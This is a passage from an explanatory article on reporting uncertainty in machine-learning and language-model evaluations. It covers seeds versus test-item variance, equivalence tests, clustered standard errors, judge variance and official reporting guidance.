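The reported number of runs should count only independent runs. For example, the MultiBERTs collection of language models has 125 finished models for a task, made by adapting each of 25 pretrained models with five seeds. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) uses only one adapted model from each pretrained model, because models that share the same pretraining are not independent.

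Printing every score takes one line and can expose an error. Readers can correct the standard deviation in the malaria study only because Siddiqui and colleagues also list the five accuracies.

An average can also hide how a model performs in the one condition a user cares about. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026) tests how well models interpret video from fixed cameras. In one task, the model has to describe the events in a video and say when each begins and ends. Cosmos3-Super scored 29.54 ± 3.31 overall (95% confidence interval over test items), but 40.61 in warehouses, 30.38 in "smart spaces" and 8.35 in transportation. The overall interval contains only the "smart spaces" score, and a city that wants to monitor traffic would learn little from it.

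#### Rewriting a claim

Siddiqui and colleagues wrote that their low standard deviation "confirms the robustness and generalization ability" of the method. Their five runs support something narrower:

In five-fold cross-validation on 15,938 images from one research institute, accuracy averaged 98.1% and ranged from 96.8% to 98.7% across folds (standard deviation 0.8 points). None of the folds included images from other institutes.

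The new version should also say whether images from one patient could fall into more than one fold. If they could, the result applies to more images of the same patients, not to new patients.

### How often papers report a spread

Reporting has improved in some fields. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (Ritzert, 2026) used a language model to extract results from 885 papers about learning from graphs, such as molecules or citation networks. The share of papers that gave standard deviations for more than 30% of their results rose from 36.4% in 2017 to about 80% in 2022, and has stayed there since. The number of runs behind a standard deviation was harder to find. It was often in an appendix, and the wording varied so much that smaller language models could not reliably extract it.

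Ritzert also compared each result with what other papers had reported for the same method on the same dataset. In 67.1% of the papers, at least one method scored significantly worse than in an earlier paper. Chance, or different methods that share a name, probably explains some of these gaps, but poor tuning is a likely cause of many. Running a badly tuned method with more seeds would give a more precise estimate of a score that is too low.

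Reporting is worse in medical imaging. Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues checked all 221 papers on segmentation (outlining organs or tumours in scans) from MICCAI 2023, a leading conference in the field, for *Confidence intervals uncovered* (2024). More than half did not assess variability at all, and only one gave confidence intervals. A later analysis of the same conference, *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (2025), also includes classification papers. Of those that reported any uncertainty, 12% gave confidence intervals.

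*Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) examined 227 papers that compare AI systems by having a language model score their answers. Fewer than a quarter stated whether the evaluation was run more than once. Estimates of the share that reported any uncertainty range from 46% to 67%.

These surveys check whether a paper reports a measure of spread, but not whether that measure is appropriate for the paper's claim. A paper can report a standard deviation for every result even if its experiments varied only the seed.

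### Claims that one method beats another

Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, studied how seeds affect comparisons between methods in medical imaging. They extended the framework from *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, which estimates the probability that the lower-scoring method is really at least as good as the higher-scoring one. In 86% of classification papers and 53% of segmentation papers, that probability was above 5%.

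The original framework allows only for the limited number of test cases. Sanchez and colleagues add the variance between seeds. For segmentation, the standard error of the difference between methods A and B becomes

SE² = (s_A² + s_B² − 2r·s_A·s_B)/n + δ_A² + δ_B²

Here n is the number of test cases, s_A and s_B are the standard deviations of the scores on individual cases, r is the correlation between the two methods' scores on the same cases, and δ_A and δ_B are the standard deviations between seeds. A larger test set shrinks the first term but not the other two.

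Sanchez and colleagues set δ to one percentage point for both methods. The table shows the lead that keeps the probability of a wrong ranking below 5%, calculated from their other values for segmentation (s = 0.197 and r = 0.67).

| Test cases | Lead needed, ignoring seeds | Lead needed with 1% seed variability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.7 points | 3.5 points |
| 300 | 1.5 points | 2.8 points |
| 1,000 | 0.8 points | 2.5 points |
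| 10,000 | 0.3 points | 2.3 points |

A one-point lead is therefore not enough at any test size, because the ranking would have a 24% chance of being wrong even with unlimited test cases. Sanchez and colleagues conclude that researchers need a lead of more than three points to be confident.

That threshold may be too high. The one-point figure comes from studies that found standard deviations between 0.2 and 2.4 points on only 16 to 188 test cases. With so few cases, part of the spread between seeds is evaluation noise, which the formula's first term already includes. Jordan's work on CIFAR-10 showed that this part can be large. Sanchez and colleagues expect variability to be lower on larger test sets and say they may have overestimated the problem there.

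The formula also assumes one training run per method. If researchers average results over five seeds per method, the seed terms shrink to a fifth, and the lead needed with 10,000 test cases falls from 2.3 to 1.1 points. A hospital choosing between two finished models can leave out the seed terms because it will use one of those models, not a retrained version.

Three seeds are enough when the difference is large. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) trains two kinds of model with three seeds each and states that its error bars are standard deviations, "not the standard error of the mean". On each of four measures, the worst run of the new method beats the best run of the old one. If the methods were equally good, all of one method's runs would beat all of the other's one time in ten on any single measure. But on the main measure the two methods' averages differ by 4.2 to 5.0 points,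 and the closest runs from the two methods are more than three points apart, so chance is a poor explanation.

### Claims that two methods are equally good

A small difference between averages does not show that two methods perform equally. In *Adaptive Observation Control for Active Visual Recognition*, Li, Wang and Wang (October 2026) trained versions of an image classifier with three seeds each. On the ImageNet-R dataset, two of the versions averaged 85.13% and 85.17%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −1.79 to 1.72 points, so either version could be better by more than a point. Li and colleagues say they describe the variation between seeds "without establishing equivalent performance".

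To support a claim of equality, researchers first choose the largest difference that would not matter, then check that the whole confidence interval lies within that margin. Equivalence tests usually use a 90% interval, which here runs from about −1.2 to 1.2 points. If Li and colleagues had chosen a margin of 1.5 points in advance, three seeds would have been enough. A margin of half a point would require roughly 20 seeds, assuming the standard deviation of the differences is close to the estimated 0.7 points. That estimate could be far off because it comes from only three differences.

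Li and colleagues paired the runs by seed number, which did not make the comparison more precise. The two versions had standard deviations of 0.37 and 0.38 points, so differences between unrelated runs would have a standard deviation of about 0.53, but the paired differences had a standard deviation of 0.7. Two different networks trained with the same seed need not have correlated results.

Pairing works better for test cases, because some images are hard for both models. Li and colleagues compared two finished models on each of the 50,000 validation images in the original ImageNet and obtained an interval of −0.40 to −0.02 points. That interval is far narrower, but it applies only to those two models and doesn't account for how results would vary with retraining.

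### What changes for large language models

Retraining a large language model is usually too expensive for an evaluator, who may not have access to its weights. Evaluators therefore usually repeat a run by asking the same finished model the same questions again. A setting called temperature controls how randomly the model picks each word, and the seed determines the random choices. The spread across these runs shows how much one model's answers vary, but it doesn't include variation from retraining.

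#### More answers or more questions

Evan Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gave a formula for the uncertainty of an average score when the model answers each of n questions K times:

variance of the average = (Var(x) + E[σ²]/K)/n

Here x is the model's long-run average score on a question, so Var(x) measures how much questions differ in difficulty. E[σ²] is the average variance between answers to the same question. Asking each question more times reduces only the second term.

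In Miller's example, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, which gives Var(x) = 1/12 and E[σ²] = 1/6. Sampling two answers per question instead of one reduces the variance of the average score by a third, and sampling four reduces it by half. Sampling more answers can never reduce it by more than two thirds, because the remaining third comes from the choice of questions.

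In *VANTAGE-Bench*, the uncertainty from the choice of test items was much larger than the variation between seeds. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 59.39 on a 163-item task that involves verifying events in a video. Resampling the items gave a 95% confidence interval of ± 7.64 points, while three runs with different seeds had a standard deviation of only 0.31. The model ran at temperature zero, where it always picks the most probable word, so the repeats were nearly identical. According to the benchmark's documentation, readers should not treat the variation between seeds as a confidence interval.

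Lowering the temperature can make a result look more stable without making it more precise. In Miller's example, a model at temperature zero would get each question either always right or always wrong. The variance between repeated answers to the same question falls from 1/6 to zero, but the variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4. With one answer per question, the total variance is still 1/4, so the score is as uncertain as before even though repeated runs now agree perfectly.

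Software can also make results look more stable than they are. When Anand asked language models to score the same answers several times, 99.8% of the repeated requests at first returned a saved copy of the earlier reply, so the models would have looked perfectly consistent to anyone who missed this.

#### Small reasoning tests

Many developers measure mathematical reasoning with AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, so each correct answer is worth 3.3 points. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine models with 20 seeds each on AIME and two other sets of mathematics problems, and reported standard deviations of 5 to 15 points.

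The upper figure, 15 points, is probably not a standard deviation. If answers to different questions vary independently, the standard deviation on 30 questions cannot exceed √(0.25/30), or 9.1 points. Fifteen points is more plausible as the gap between the best and worst of 20 runs. That gap is typically about 3.7 standard deviations, which would make the standard deviation about 4 points.

*Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) reports much smaller standard deviations on AIME, from 0.7 to 1.2 points, for models that were not retrained between runs. They are smaller mostly because each score averages 32 answers per question. Multiplying by √32 gives about 4 to 7 points for one answer per question, which roughly agrees with the earlier study. A reader who did not know the number of answers could easily think these models were more reliable.

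#### Questions that come in clusters

Standard errors are too small if they treat related questions as independent. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several questions wrong. For one set of real results, Miller calculated a standard error of 0.44 points when treating the questions as independent and 1.34 when grouping them by passage. The 9,622 questions were therefore about as informative as 1,000 independent ones. On MGSM, which has the same 250 mathematics problems in ten languages, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. The software library *evalci* (2026) calculates clustered standard errors from ordinary evaluation files.

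#### What retraining would add

Testing one model repeatedly cannot show how much its results would change if it were trained again. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports three training runs that adapted a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek and differed only in the seed. Scores varied more between these runs than after any change to the data or training recipe. All three models reasoned entirely in Greek, but the share of replies that lacked the required answer line ranged from 3% to 41%. Stability across training runs on one measure therefore doesn't show that other measures are stable.

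#### Who scores the answers

When another language model scores the answers, the choice of judge adds an error that asking more questions does not reduce. Judges disagree about which systems are better, and Anand shows that this disagreement contributes a variance of σ²/J for J judges. On MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks, the smallest difference that one judge could reliably detect was 0.63 on a five-point scale with 30 questions and still 0.54 with all 80.

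Anand found 17 published improvements on MT-Bench, and all of them were below that limit. Their median was 0.17 after conversion to the same scale. The comparison is slightly harsh because Anand used general scoring instructions. MT-Bench's own instructions are more precise, and using them lowered the limit from 0.61 to 0.56 in a matched test with 30 questions. Asking judges which of two answers is better removes most of their disagreement, but it introduces a bias towards the first answer. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer appeared first than when it appeared second.

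#### A different test set-up

The software around a model can also change its score. For example, a model might score 100% on a reasoning benchmark in a test set-up adapted for its developer's models, but only 70% in the standard one.

If the developer repeated the adapted test ten times and the model scored 100% each time, the standard deviation would be zero, and the ten runs would not show that the model could score 30 points lower in another set-up. Both scores would be useful, since the first shows what the model can do with suitable software and the second shows how it does in a common set-up. A company that builds its own software around the model will have a third set-up and should test the model in that.

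Readers often cannot tell which set-up produced a score. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) examined eight papers on benchmarks for AI agents and found that none fully identified the software environment of its tests. *SafeLLM4SE* (2026), a proposed reporting standard for software engineering, therefore requires the exact model version and the date and time of the run.

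### What official and professional guidance asks for

Most guidance asks evaluators to report uncertainty, but only some of it specifies which kind. The most exact is the author checklist from the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, reproduced in *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026). It requires authors to name the source of variability, such as the data split or the starting weights, to explain how they calculated the error bars, and to state whether the bars show standard deviations or standard errors.

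Regulators and government institutes are less specific. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) notes that the US Food and Drug Administration requires confidence intervals when companies submit AI-enabled medical devices for approval. In January 2026, NIST published a draft of voluntary practices for testing language models, which it announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. According to ExecutiveGov, a news site, the draft recommends confidence intervals or standard errors. Both leave developers to choose whether to compute the interval over seeds or over test cases, and one can be many times wider than the other.

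NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* recommends that evaluators define what a score measures before calculating its uncertainty. NIST tested 22 language models on three benchmarks. Some pairs of models differed significantly on a benchmark's fixed questions but not on the broader set of similar questions. Two evaluators who define the score differently could therefore use the same data, both report valid 95% intervals, and disagree about whether one model is better.

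Guidance on performance outside the test data varies more. In medicine, the TRIPOD+AI reporting checklist (2024) calls for studies of prediction models to state whether they develop a model, validate one or do both. It also calls for confidence intervals and, where researchers have examined them, differences in performance between clusters such as hospitals. PROBAST+AI (2025), a tool for assessing such studies, has separate questions for model development and evaluation.

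NIST's January draft on evaluating language models advises evaluators not to generalise results beyond the benchmark's intended scope. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from a network of government institutes in nine countries and the European Union, recommends several trials per question and some measure of uncertainty. It also says that test conditions should reflect actual use as far as practical. For a customer-service product, that includes prompt format, conversation style and task difficulty.

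The network's document also notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that the test was sound on its own terms, for example free of leakage. This differs from what medical statisticians call internal validation, which is testing on data from the same population. External validity means that results under test conditions carry over to real-world conditions. Repeated runs on one dataset help demonstrate reproducibility but not external validity.
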